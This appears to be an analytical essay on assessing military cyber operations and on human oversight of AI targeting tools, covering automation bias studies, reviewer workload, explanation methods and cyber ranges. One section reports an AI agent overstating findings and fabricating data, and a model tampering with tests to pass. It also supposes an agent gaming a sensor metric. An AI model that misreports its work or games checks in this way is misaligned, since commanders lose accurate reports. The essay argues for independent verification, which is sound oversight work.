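In November 2016, American cyber forces and their partners attacked ISIS's media operation. The group ran its worldwide distribution through ten core accounts and servers, according to NPR's *How The U.S. Hacked ISIS* (2019). On the first night, operators locked members out of their accounts, deleted files and crossed each target off a large sheet of paper on the wall.

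General Paul Nakasone, who led the task force, told NPR that he knew within 60 minutes that the operation was succeeding. In that hour he could see targets going down, which was good evidence of performance but very little evidence of effectiveness. His staff were more careful in slides dated 14 November. They rated the execution "green", with one indicator at amber, but left out effectiveness because they were still collecting data on it.

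U.S. Cyber Command's *USCYBERCOM 30-Day Assessment of Operation GLOWING* concluded that the operation had imposed "time and resource costs" on ISIS. The command found the full impact difficult to assess and described some effects as temporary. Its *USCYBERCOM 120-Day Assessment of Operation GLOWING* printed the 30-day figures in brackets beside the new ones for comparison. SecurityWeek reported that the later assessment pointed to a "significant reduction" in the group's online campaign. Three people who knew the internal reports told NPR that six months into the operation, most of the group's media servers were down and ISIS had not managed to rebuild them.

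"Time and resource costs" is a weak measure of effectiveness, because almost any interruption takes up some of an enemy's time. The number of days ISIS needed to replace a server might have been a better measure. Before the operation, according to NPR, new communication hubs appeared almost as soon as a server went down, so the staff had a baseline.

Cyber Command seems to have seen the problem in its 30-day assessment, which recommends measures of effectiveness that planners can measure, that follow from clear objectives, and that fit what intelligence staff know or are likely to learn. The last condition is easy to forget, but a measure such as the time an order takes to reach a battery is useless if nobody can intercept messages there. The command also recorded that the intelligence agencies knew the plan in advance and had prepared to watch for its effects, a success worth copying.

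### Why the effects are hard to see

A cyber operation can leave the force unable to observe its result. The task force may be watching the headquarters through the same link it is slowing, and an enemy who notices the intrusion will probably cut off its access. Reversible effects also leave little evidence. Once the routers return to normal, no one can tell by inspecting them how slow they were at midnight, so the staff have only the measurements they took during the night.

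The enemy can also hide or fake an effect. The headquarters could send dummy messages over the slowed link while its real orders travel by radio, or let the link go silent so that the task force thinks the operation has worked and stops looking. Sometimes the attacker makes assessment harder by disguising the attack. In a later phase of Glowing Symphony, operators made their interference look like slow downloads and forgotten passwords. ISIS members who blamed their own IT department would not mention an attack in their messages, so analysts had to look for arguments about computer problems.

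The Viasat attack illustrates how long the higher levels of assessment can take. On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russian troops crossed into Ukraine, attackers disabled modems on KA-SAT, a satellite broadband network owned by the American company Viasat. The network's operators noticed the loss at once. Starting at 04:15 UTC, large numbers of modems went offline within about 45 minutes, according to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), published five weeks later. The attack hit most of the active modems in Ukraine and tens of thousands of customers elsewhere in Europe. A factory reset could restore a modem, though Viasat also shipped nearly 30,000 new ones.

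The Viasat hack's effect on Ukraine's army took much longer to assess. In early March, Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cyber official, spoke of "a really huge loss in communications", and many journalists took him to mean military communications. In May, MIT Technology Review's *Russia hacked an American satellite company one hour before the Ukraine invasion* (2022) still called the attack's effectiveness an open question. Later that year, Zhora said in Zero Day's *Viasat Hack "Did Not" Have Huge Impact on Ukrainian Military Communications* that satellite links were only a backup and that the forces, which mainly used land lines, had kept coordinating. Critics objected that land lines do not reach the front, where soldiers would have needed the backup once Russia jammed their radios.

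Bateman (2022), in *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine*, attributes the Viasat attack to Russian military intelligence and reports conflicting assessments of its effects. One expert called it "perhaps the most strategically impactful cyber operation in wartime history", while another thought it gave Russia no military advantage. The experts did not dispute that the modems had gone down, but they disagreed about the effects on the wider system and the mission. Bateman found an effect on front-line communications plausible but unconfirmed. He also warns that the main sources have their own interests. Ukraine has reasons to sound upbeat, and a company in Viasat's position may want to play down the damage.

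Nine months after the 2022 attack on Viasat, Aerospace America still found no agreed public technical account of how it had unfolded. According to CyberScoop, a Viasat executive disclosed a second line of attack in August 2023, and The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents* carried a similar account from the NSA. The attackers could presumably see modems disconnect, but they would have needed sources inside the Ukrainian army to learn whether a brigade had missed an order.

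### What AI can add

Researchers have given assessment less attention than target selection. Maathuis's 2022 study of explainable AI, for example, concentrated on the earlier phases of targeting. AI could still help with several parts of assessment.

Telemetry is data that equipment reports automatically, such as a router's load. Software can combine thousands of these readings a minute to chart a network link's capacity through the night. The software can't detect orders sent by radio, and an enemy who has regained control of a router can falsify its readings.

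Change detection compares a network before and after an operation and flags the differences, but networks change all the time. If a tool checks 500 measurements, each with a 1 per cent chance of looking unusual on an ordinary night, it will flag about five even if the operation did nothing. Staff who hope the operation succeeded can then pick whichever of the five support that conclusion. They can prevent this by choosing, before the operation starts, the few measures that will count.

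A language model can transcribe and translate intercepted conversations and search them for signs of disruption. A battery commander's complaint that no orders have come may reveal more about the wider system than a night of traffic data. But disciplined units may say nothing over the radio, couriers leave no transmissions to intercept, and an enemy who suspects eavesdropping can stage a complaint.

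Where the task force has no sensors, a simulation can estimate what should have happened. The staff enter the link's reduced capacity, and the software calculates how late the orders would arrive. But if the model leaves out the headquarters' use of radio, the simulation will show a success every time. The commander therefore needs to know which parts of an assessment were observed and which were simulated.

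### How much a silent link proves

Suppose the staff have learned that the enemy's radios are unreliable and now put the operation's chance of success at 70 per cent. Success means that the batteries did not get orders in time. During the six hours, the staff's sensors record no military messages on the link. The staff estimate that the link falls silent in 95 per cent of successes, but also in 40 per cent of failures, because a headquarters that has switched to radio also stops using the link.

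By Bayes' rule, the probability of success given silence is:

(0.70 × 0.95) / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.40) = 0.665 / 0.785 ≈ 0.85

Silence on the link therefore raises the probability that the operation succeeded only from 70 to about 85 per cent. The table also shows what the staff could learn by listening to the headquarters' radio, on the assumption that when the link is silent, the radio is also quiet in 90 per cent of successes and 20 per cent of failures.

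| What the staff observe | Probability of success |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 70% |
| Link still busy | 16% |
| Link silent | 85% |
| Link silent, radio quiet | 96% |
| Link silent, radio busy | 41% |

A busy link would have been much stronger evidence that the operation failed than a silent link is that it succeeded. The radio is more useful than further study of the link because it can distinguish between the two main explanations for the silence. Deception would weaken the evidence further. If the enemy often feigns defeat, and the link falls silent in 80 per cent of failures, silence raises the probability of success to only 73 per cent.

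### What would have happened anyway

Even if the batteries received no orders, the operation may not be the reason, because the headquarters may have had none to send. To measure the operation's effect, the staff have to compare what happened that night with what would have happened without it. They cannot observe the latter, but they can estimate it from a similar link that they left alone.

Suppose the targeted link normally carries 200 military messages a night and carried 40 during the operation, a fall of 80 per cent. The operation may not have caused all of that fall. Traffic on another headquarters' link, which the task force did not touch, fell from 150 messages to 60 on the same night, perhaps because the front was quiet.

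| | Normal night | Night of the operation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched link | 150 | 60 | −60% |
| Targeted link, if it had followed the untouched one | 200 | 80 | −60% |
| Targeted link, as measured | 200 | 40 | −80% |

On this estimate, the operation stopped 40 messages, a quarter of the apparent fall of 160. The comparison works only if traffic on the two links usually rises and falls together and the operation does not affect the untouched link. If the enemy sends some of its diverted orders over the untouched link, that link's traffic will fall less than it otherwise would, and the staff will overestimate the operation's effect.

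The evidence on Glowing Symphony has the same difficulty. Martelle cites Audrey Alexander's research on English-language extremist activity on Twitter. That activity had been falling since February 2016, with repeated recoveries, but it dropped sharply in November 2016 and had not recovered by April 2017. The timing fits the operation well but, as Martelle says, this is a correlation.

Another measure, the monthly output of official ISIS media, gives a different result. In *Down, but Not Out*, Milton (2018) analysed more than 13,000 official ISIS videos and images. Monthly output peaked at 754 in August 2015 and fell for a year before the operation began. It then rose slightly and stayed at the higher level until February 2017, a period that includes all of Cyber Command's 30-day assessment. The steep decline began only in June 2017, and output had fallen to 44 by June 2018.

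Milton's figures do not prove that the operation failed. Output might have risen further without it, and the operation may have done more to stop people from finding the videos than to stop ISIS from making them. NPR acknowledges that the cause of the group's later difficulties online is hard to establish. ISIS was also losing territory, money and recruits, and it had announced the deaths of about 100 media workers since July 2015. NPR lists the end of the magazine *Dabiq* among the signs of decline, but ISIS published the last issue in July 2016, before the operation, and had launched a replacement by September.

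It is also unclear whether the fall in releases made much difference to the mission. Milton doubts that ISIS needed hundreds of releases a month once its name was known, and notes that its ideology continued to inspire attacks while output fell.

A force with many similar targets can sometimes get better evidence of an operation's effects. If it plans to disrupt 40 accounts, it could first disrupt 20 chosen at random and compare the two groups after a few days. Commanders will often refuse, because the delay leaves half the accounts working and may warn their owners. The method also can't be used to assess a one-night operation against a single telecom link.

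### Why an agent should not judge its own success

Nakasone's early confidence came from watching his own team's work. An AI agent that reports on its own operation has a similar view of events, and may also report things that did not happen.

The September 2025 campaign in which attackers used Claude to break into several networks is the best-documented case. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data. Claude claimed to have obtained login details that turned out not to work, and presented public information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic gave no error rate, so the case does not establish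 how common the problem is.

An agent can also meet its stated goal in a way that defeats the purpose. In June 2026 METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, found that the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated. In a hypothetical test of 100 runs, an agent passes 50 honestly, passes 20 by tampering with the test, and fails 30. Its success rate is 70 per cent if the testers count the cheating as success, 50 per cent if they count it as failure, and about 63 per cent if they leave those runs out.

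Suppose the agent's task in the telecom operation is to cut the reading on one traffic sensor by 90%. It could slow the link or reroute traffic around the sensor. Both would produce the same reading, and the agent could truthfully report that it had completed its task.

The commander should therefore treat an agent's report as one piece of evidence. If the agent reports success after 95 per cent of successful operations and 60 per cent of failed ones, its report raises the 70 per cent chance of success only to about 79 per cent. If it bases the report on the silent link, and the staff have already taken that into account, the report adds no new evidence.

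Someone other than the agent that carried out the operation has to judge its effects, using data that the agent could not alter. This could be a separate team that has its own sensors and sees the raw measurements before it reads the agent's conclusion. A second AI system can help if it does not share the agent's model and log. People who carry out operations need this separation too. Cyber Command assessed its own operation against ISIS, although it also drew on the judgement of the intelligence agencies.

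### Looking for harm to civilians

All the measures so far concern the enemy, and none of them would reveal that an ambulance arrived late.

Much of the civilian harm from the Viasat attack occurred far from the war. Among customers of satellite internet providers, almost 9,000 Nordnet subscribers in France lost service, as did about a third of bigblu's 40,000 European customers, according to the European Commission's *Massive Cyber-attack on Satellites* (2022). The German company Enercon lost its remote connection to 5,800 wind turbines. The turbines kept running, and Germany's cyber security agency expected no effect on grid stability because grid operators had other ways to communicate, Euronews (2022) reported four days after the attack. Reconnecting over 95 per cent of the turbines took until 19 April, according to Modern Power Systems' *Enercon turbines disrupted by satellite cyber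 attack* (2022).

Viasat sold its service to most of these people through distributors, and only the distributors could identify the customers who had lost it. Identifying them would have been even harder for an attacker than for Viasat.

The NotPetya malware of June 2017 did far more damage. On the first day, victims saw a ransom demand, so it looked like crime. Within days, researchers concluded that its makers could not restore the data even if a victim paid. The costs took longer to calculate. In August, the shipping company Maersk estimated its losses at $200 million to $300 million. Britain and the United States publicly blamed the Russian military in February 2018.

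The clearest account of how NotPetya harmed patients came more than three years after the attack, in the U.S. Department of Justice's 2020 charges over Olympic Destroyer, which covered both attacks. The department put the losses of just three victims at nearly $1 billion. One of them, the Pennsylvania hospital group Heritage Valley, lost its cardiology, radiology and surgery computer systems for about a week and its administrative systems for almost a month. An attacker who counted only the disabled machines in Ukraine would have recorded a success and missed the damage to these hospitals.

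A lack of reported harm is poor evidence that no harm occurred. Suppose each operation has a 10 per cent chance of interrupting a hospital service. If staff learned of every interruption, the chance of their hearing of none in 20 operations would be 12 per cent (0.9 to the power of 20). If they learned of only one interruption in four, it would be 60 per cent (0.975 to the power of 20). A force that heard of none could easily conclude, wrongly, that its operations are harmless.

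The staff therefore need a separate search, with its own measures and preferably its own team. For the telecom operation, they could compare ambulance response times that night with those on other nights and in a neighbouring town on a different network. Aid organisations may be able to ask the hospital directly. AI can search local news and social media in the enemy's language, but it will miss posts from people who are still offline. The search has to continue for weeks, since a lost patient record may not cause harm until the patient's next appointment.

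### Correcting the next forecast

Before the operation, the staff forecast how likely each hospital service was to fail and for how long. If they recorded those forecasts as numbers, they can now compare them with what happened. Planners of Operation Glowing Symphony expected it to affect the distribution of ISIS media "significantly". Their assessment repeats that expectation, but readers can't tell what size of effect would have fallen short of it.

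The more evidence there is behind a forecast, the less one result should change it. A simple rule treats the old forecast *p* as if it rested on *n* comparable cases. If *x* outages then occur in *m* new operations, the new forecast is (*np* + *x*) / (*n* + *m*). The staff had put the chance of losing ambulance dispatch at 1 per cent.

| Evidence behind the 1 per cent forecast | After one operation without an outage | After one operation with an outage |
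|---|---|---|
| Worth 100 cases | 0.99% | 2% |
| Worth 10 cases | 0.9% | 10% |

A night without an outage changes almost nothing in either row, so one harmless operation is not a reason to be less careful. An outage should change the forecast a great deal if the staff based it on little evidence, as they did here.

Forecasting errors are easier to detect across many operations. If the staff forecast a 10 per cent chance of an outage in each of 20 independent operations, they should expect about two outages. If they find six, the forecasts were almost certainly too low, because six or more would occur only about 1 per cent of the time if the forecasts were correct. The staff should then raise the forecast probability and look for the cause of the error, such as old maps or a model that omits shared equipment.

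A forecasting tool that learns from past operations needs results that someone has checked. If it learns from the agents' own claims, it will overestimate how often operations succeed. It will also underestimate civilian harm if staff record "none found" after operations in which nobody looked. For example, if staff never managed to contact a hospital about a particular night, they should leave that night out of the calculation rather than count it as a night without an outage.

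## Human oversight of AI recommendations

Someone has to catch mistakes in an AI system's forecast before a cyber operation, because correcting them afterwards doesn't help a patient whose ambulance the operation delayed. Armed forces usually give that job to the people who use the system. How many mistakes they can catch depends partly on when they can intervene.

A person can oversee an AI system by approving each action ("in the loop"), by monitoring the system and stopping it if necessary ("on the loop"), or by setting limits beforehand and leaving it to work within them. Each of these roles requires time, independent information, competence and the authority to refuse.

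| | Starting each action | Monitoring and stopping | Setting limits beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the invented operation | Approve every change to a router's settings | Watch the traffic while an agent works | Permit two routers, one kind of change and six hours |
| Time | Enough to check each recommendation | Enough to notice a problem before it does harm | Enough to think through what could go wrong |
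| Independent information | Evidence other than the tool's own summary | A reading of hospital traffic that the agent can't alter | Facts about the network that will still be true on the night |
| Competence | Recognise a wrong recommendation | Tell a fault from an ordinary change in traffic | Know how the agent behaves in unfamiliar conditions |
| Authority | Refuse without having to justify the delay | Stop the operation without asking first | Withhold the agent altogether |

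Devitt (2022), who studies military ethics at the University of Queensland, argues that people are to blame for a harmful decision only if they understood the situation, could intervene and were free to decide. An operator in intelligence, targeting or effects assessment who cannot question an AI system's output is not well enough informed to be responsible for it. Devitt worries that armed forces will put good people in this position, and that society will punish them after an accident while those who built the system escape blame.

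Suppose again that an agent has mislabelled hospital traffic as military. An officer who sees only that label has the authority to refuse the agent's next command but no reason to, so the log will show the officer's approval even though nobody has checked the label.

### The 2026 targeting doctrine

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised joint targeting doctrine without announcing it. Bloomberg, which reviewed the document, reported that it describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a human initiating actions. A new chapter on targeting describes a future with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and adds that fast-moving wars and adversaries' progress in AI may require completely autonomous systems.

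The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. Commanders remain responsible for priorities, effects and timing, whatever automated tools they use. The document calls for clear ethical guidelines on AI-supported decisions but, according to Bloomberg, does not provide them.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. The official said commanders remain in charge of every decision. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Hegseth told senators much the same in the spring.

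The doctrine and the reply can both be accurate, since the new chapter concerns future systems and the official was describing present ones. But "in charge" is ambiguous, because a commander who monitors an AI system is responsible for actions that nobody approved individually. The official also did not say whether slowing two routers would count as a critical decision.

Lyngaas reports that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions but sets no explicit limit on where in the process they may use AI. The US directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but excludes cyber capabilities.

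Speed is the main practical worry. Sources told Lyngaas that tools such as Claude had flagged potential targets in the Iran war far faster than people could. Some members of Congress have asked whether AI was partly at fault for a February strike that hit an Iranian elementary school. Critics raised speed again at a Washington hearing in September, which Oliverio (2026) covered in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

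### Experiments on following and rejecting advice

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without giving contrary evidence due weight, leads to two kinds of mistake. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research that calls them errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it.

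*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) reports the best-known experiment in a military setting. The researchers gave 9,000 adults in nine countries 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or an adversary's. In most rounds, participants then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

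People with the least background in AI changed their answer about 20 per cent of the time after receiving AI advice. This figure was 25 per cent among those with some background and 16 per cent among those with the most. A little knowledge of AI may therefore make people rely on it more. These figures include changes to both right and wrong answers, so they measure reliance rather than error. Only 25 people answered both of the study's factual questions about AI correctly, so the study provides little evidence about real experts.

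*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025, and compared them with 702 members of the public from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The results for advice come from the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer against a guide.

| | Cadets | Public |
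|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice, without advice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed AI advice when it was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to right AI advice, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The lower figures for following wrong advice, 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, look reassuring partly because they include rounds in which the advice was right. The adjusted estimates are more useful to a commander who wants to know what happens when a tool makes a mistake. On either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. They also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested, while hearing this made almost no difference to the public.

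Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and education about AI may explain the difference, but say they can't prove it. The cadets were volunteers who received a small course credit, and the researchers surveyed them three years after surveying the public. The cadets were also much better at the task, although the adjusted estimates take this into account. The public did little better than chance in practice, which gave many of them good reason to want help.

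The rates of about 45 per cent for rejecting correct advice are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer. Yet their total of 516 rounds for the cadets is close to the roughly 524 easier rounds (236 × 5 × 4/9) in which cadets should have received AI advice, whether or not it contradicted them. The rates therefore probably include rounds in which participants kept a correct answer that the AI had confirmed, and the real rejection rate could be much lower.

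There is also evidence that people reject good advice. Kahn and colleagues recount how the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after the ship's combat system had correctly identified it as civilian. *Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms often cause people to stop using automation. In the telecom operation, staff who had dealt with ten false warnings that week could easily dismiss a correct warning that a router carries hospital traffic.

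Studies of other professions suggest that experts are less prone to automation bias than members of the public. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. In all four studies without it, experts did tasks that resembled their real work. The evidence of bias was much weaker in the other studies with those conditions. Many of the other participants were online workers with little reason to check carefully.

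The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by an AI system. They corrected wrong labels less often when doing so took extra work, or when they had a more favourable view of AI.

No published experiment of this kind seems to have tested cyber analysts. Checking a recommendation is probably harder for them than for participants in the aircraft task, who could see an aircraft's wings on the screen, because an analyst may have to ask another team for data to find out who uses a router. The aircraft experiments also could not measure errors of omission, which are a serious risk with software that shows analysts only the events it has flagged.

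### How long a reviewer has

If an AI system makes 1,000 recommendations a day, ten reviewers working eight-hour days can spend 288 seconds on each. If it makes 20,000, they have about 14 seconds, barely enough time to read a recommendation and press a button. If a proper check takes five minutes, the team could do 960 a day, or about 5 per cent of the 20,000.

The number of wrong recommendations that reviewers approve is *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*), where *N* is the number of recommendations, *e* is the share that are wrong and *c* is the share of wrong ones that reviewers catch. The figures in the table are calculated on the assumption that 5 per cent of recommendations are wrong and that reviewers approve every correct one.

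| Recommendations per day | Seconds for each | Wrong | Share caught | Wrong ones approved | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 288 | 50 | 90% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 288 | 50 | 60% | 20 | 2.1% |
| 20,000 | 14 | 1,000 | 60% | 400 | 2.1% |
| 20,000 | 14 | 1,000 | 20% | 800 | 4.0% |

In the last row, review takes 80 hours of work a day but lowers the error rate only from 5 to 4 per cent. An armed force could still truthfully report that a human had approved every recommendation.

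Reviewers also reject correct recommendations. If 19,000 of a day's 20,000 recommendations were correct and reviewers rejected 10 per cent of those, the force would lose 1,900 good recommendations that day.

The catch rates in the table are invented. A staff would have to measure its own, because research does not predict catch rates well. Earlier work cited in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) found that people are especially likely to skip independent checks when they have too much to think about. But *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, describes the evidence on time pressure as mixed and suggests that the effect depends on the task.

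A more accurate tool may not reduce the number of wrong recommendations that reviewers approve. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Suppose a new version cuts the share of wrong recommendations from 5 to 2.5 per cent, but reviewers come to trust it and catch 20 per cent of the mistakes instead of 60. In a day of 20,000 recommendations, they would approve 400 wrong ones, as many as before.

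### What LIME and SHAP explain

Developers often add explanations in the hope that reviewers will find mistakes faster. Two common methods, LIME and SHAP, estimate how much each input influenced a model's output.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains one recommendation at a time. The software makes many altered copies of the case, for instance by removing an entry on the network map or changing the timing of some messages, and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a simple formula to the results, usually a weighted sum of the inputs, giving more importance to copies closer to the original. The weights in this formula are the explanation, and they describe the model only near that one case. Because the alterations are random, running LIME twice can produce different weights.

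SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its members. For each input, it calculates the average change in the model's output when that input is added, across every order in which the inputs could be added.

Suppose a tool estimates the probability that a router carries no hospital traffic. Its two inputs are the staff's network map, which shows the hospital on another router, and a short traffic sample containing no hospital addresses.

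| Inputs the tool uses | Probability of no hospital traffic |
|---|---|
| Neither | 20% |
| Map only | 60% |
| Traffic sample only | 50% |
| Both | 95% |

The map adds 40 percentage points if it comes first and 45 if it comes after the sample, so its SHAP value is the average, 42.5 points. The sample adds 30 points if it comes first and 35 if it comes after the map, so its value is 32.5. Together they account for the full 75-point rise from 20 to 95 per cent.

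With 20 inputs there are more than a million combinations, so practical versions of SHAP estimate the Shapley values. They also have to fill in the inputs they leave out, often with values from other cases, which can create combinations that would never occur on a real network.

Even a perfect SHAP calculation shows only how the model used the map, not whether the map is correct. If the provider had moved the hospital to this router yesterday, the map's SHAP value would still be 42.5 points. The explanation would help a reviewer who knew the map was three weeks old see how much the recommendation depends on it. Without knowing the map's age, a reviewer might find the explanation convincing, since a map and a traffic sample are sensible things to rely on.

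When a language model explains a recommendation in ordinary words, it generates the explanation in the same way as the rest of its answer, so the explanation may not match how the model arrived at the recommendation.

According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. For the telecom operation, the most useful explanation might be a link to the map entry with its date beside it.

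### Handlers, human-centred AI and command

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, argues that familiarity with an AI system matters more than transparency, and that people should act as the system's "handlers" instead of its users. Wood compares opaque military AI with a combat dog, whose handler can't see why it behaves as it does but has worked with it long enough to sense when something is wrong.

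Under this proposal, the future handlers would be present while developers train the system, and would try to trick or break it. During an operation, they would be responsible for what the system did and would have to halt any strike they judged too dangerous for civilians. Afterwards, they would help technicians find faults and have a say in any retraining.

The proposal deals well with competence and authority, two needs that software alone can't meet. A reviewer who has seen a tool misread old maps in training is more likely to check the map's age in a real operation. Wood also recognises that the comparison with dogs fails in some respects. A fault in one AI system can spread across a network of them, unlike a mistake by one dog, and soldiers can become too attached to machines that are meant to be expendable. One bomb-disposal soldier ran about 50 metres under machine-gun fire to rescue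 a robot.

The approach is harder to apply in cyber operations. An agent's handler may see only the agent's own reports, whereas a dog handler can watch the dog. Handlers also need feedback to develop intuition, but they may never learn whether the hospital lost its records system. If a supplier replaces the model every few months, much of a handler's experience may no longer apply. Handlers also cannot easily attend the training of a commercial model developed for millions of customers. Wood only sketches the approach and leaves the technical and institutional details to later work, so it is too early to tell whether handlers would catch more errors than ordinary reviewers.

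In *Human-Centred AI in Military Cyber Operations* (2024), Maathuis puts human needs, reasoning, input, control and feedback at the centre of a system throughout its life. For a proportionality assessment, for example, developers would set the levels of autonomy and interaction during the design phase. In her view, a system should ideally combine high levels of human control and automation.

Combining automation with human judgment is possible when automation does the searching and a person has time to judge the results. It is much harder when automation produces 20,000 recommendations for ten people. Maathuis does not say how many decisions one person can control or how many mistakes they should catch, and she reports no experiment. Her emphasis on feedback is still useful, because a staff that records every refusal and later checks whether the refusal was right can improve both the tool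 and its reviewers.

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, want to replace the better-known idea of meaningful human control. Drawing on earlier research, they list what control usually requires:

- training and clear information for operators;
- a means of intervening and enough time to use it;
- a predictable, well-tested system;
- accountability throughout the system's life.

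One view is that direct control is too restrictive for war, because an enemy can cut the connection and requiring a human in every decision gives up the advantage of speed.

Hepworth and colleagues propose an alternative based on mission command, in which commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and why, and let them work out how. An AI system would likewise act on its own within the commander's intent. They argue that responsibility doesn't disappear, because a chain of people still decides to deploy the system.

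Mission command depends on a subordinate who understands the commander's intent, and an AI agent may not. Hepworth and colleagues include a table, drawn from earlier work, of whether machines can meet the principles of mission command. It lists "no" for mutual trust and "yes and no" for understanding, commander's intent, orders and initiative. An agent told to "keep the batteries from getting timely orders" may not infer that cutting off a hospital is ruled out, so the commander has to write such limits down.

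According to Hepworth and colleagues, Devitt used the same term earlier for something more concrete. In her version, commanders give "advance control directives", much as patients write down in advance which treatments they would accept. A directive for the telecom operation might be "restore the link if hospital traffic falls by 10 per cent". Testers can check whether an agent obeys such a directive much more easily than whether it follows a general statement of intent.

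### Choosing between the remedies

A staff with too many recommendations can try to improve its review in several ways.

| Remedy | What it improves | Main cost | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check a random sample thoroughly | Knowledge of how often the tool is wrong | Hours of expert time | Most mistakes are outside the sample |
| Make reviewers answer or compare alternatives first | Independent thinking | Much of the time that AI saved | Reviewers cling to a wrong first answer |
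| Ask a second person or use a second source | The share of mistakes caught | Twice the work, or more data | Both checks use the same faulty record |
| Slow down for grave decisions | Time to find evidence | Missed opportunities | Reviewers have nothing new to examine |

Sampling measures errors much better than it prevents them. If the team checks 500 of 20,000 recommendations at five minutes each, it uses about 42 of its 80 hours. Finding 25 mistakes would suggest an error rate of roughly 3 to 7 per cent, but 97.5 per cent of the recommendations would remain unchecked. Supervisors can also measure how well reviewers catch errors by planting known ones in their queue. If reviewers catch 30 out of 50, their true catch rate is probably between 46 and 72 per cent. Supervisors must ensure that nobody acts on the 20 that were missed.

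Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*. The cadets in both aircraft experiments decided first in every round, so staff who see the AI's answer first might follow wrong advice more often than the cadets did. A quicker method is to show reviewers two or three options with the evidence for each, without marking a favourite. Either method could also make people more likely to reject good advice, so supervisors should measure both kinds of mistake.

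If two reviewers each catch 60 per cent of mistakes independently, together they catch 84 per cent. Of the 1,000 wrong recommendations in the earlier example, 160 would get through, compared with 400 with one reviewer. But if the same ten people have to do both reviews, each review gets about seven seconds and the catch rate may fall. As in attribution, the second reviewer should not see the first one's decision.

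Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review that found independent verification to be among the most effective design measures against automation bias. Software can do some of this verification. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg they hoped software would automatically compare targets with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for people to examine. Such a check might catch a school beside a naval base, but it would be less useful in cyber operations because no public map shows which router a hospital uses.

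A slower tempo is easiest to justify when a mistake could kill someone and the decision can wait. Suppose 300 of the 20,000 recommendations concern equipment that hospitals or emergency services might share. Checking each for ten minutes would take 50 hours. The team could use the remaining 30 hours to check 360 other recommendations thoroughly, chosen at random, and let the software act on the rest only where a mistake would do little harm and be easy to reverse.

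Cory Simpson, a former legal adviser to US Special Operations Command, told Lyngaas that AI is greatly increasing how fast commanders have to make decisions. But the staff of the telecom operation have days to find out whether the routers also carry the hospital's traffic. One analyst could reach a view before opening the tool's recommendation, and another could check the recommendation against newer data from a separate source.

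## Testing, legal review and permission to use

Careful reviewers can't make up for a failure to test the agent before the operation. In the telecom case, testers would first run the agent on a copy of the network. Lawyers would then review whether the force may use such a tool at all, and the commander would decide whether to use it on these two routers.

### What a cyber range can reproduce

A cyber range is a closed network on which a force can test its tools without affecting real systems. The Pentagon's National Cyber Range Complex has several sites in the United States and is free to its users, according to the Department of War's *Test and Evaluation of Cyberspace Effects and Enabling Capabilities* (2026). This instruction has governed the testing of American cyber weapons since July 2026.

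On a range, testers can install the same model of router with the same software and fill the links with artificial hospital and military traffic. Because they created the traffic, they know which part belongs to the hospital and can measure whether the agent slows it. They can also repeat a failure many times to find its cause, which would be irresponsible with a real ambulance service.

The range's copy of a network can only be as accurate as the testers' knowledge of the original. If the provider's engineers changed a setting last week, the range will still have the old one. Testers also can't use a range to find out how those engineers would react to a slow link at night, or whether the hospital's dispatchers know how to use a radio. If 2 per cent of commercial networks have a backup arrangement that the range leaves out, and the agent always slows hospital traffic on those networks, it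 could pass every test and still fail on 2 per cent of real networks.

The test range also has to keep the agent from getting out. The American instruction requires a formal assessment of hazards, including any way the tool could affect critical infrastructure, before testers settle their plan. They then use the assessment to set strict boundaries for the test.

### How many clean runs are enough

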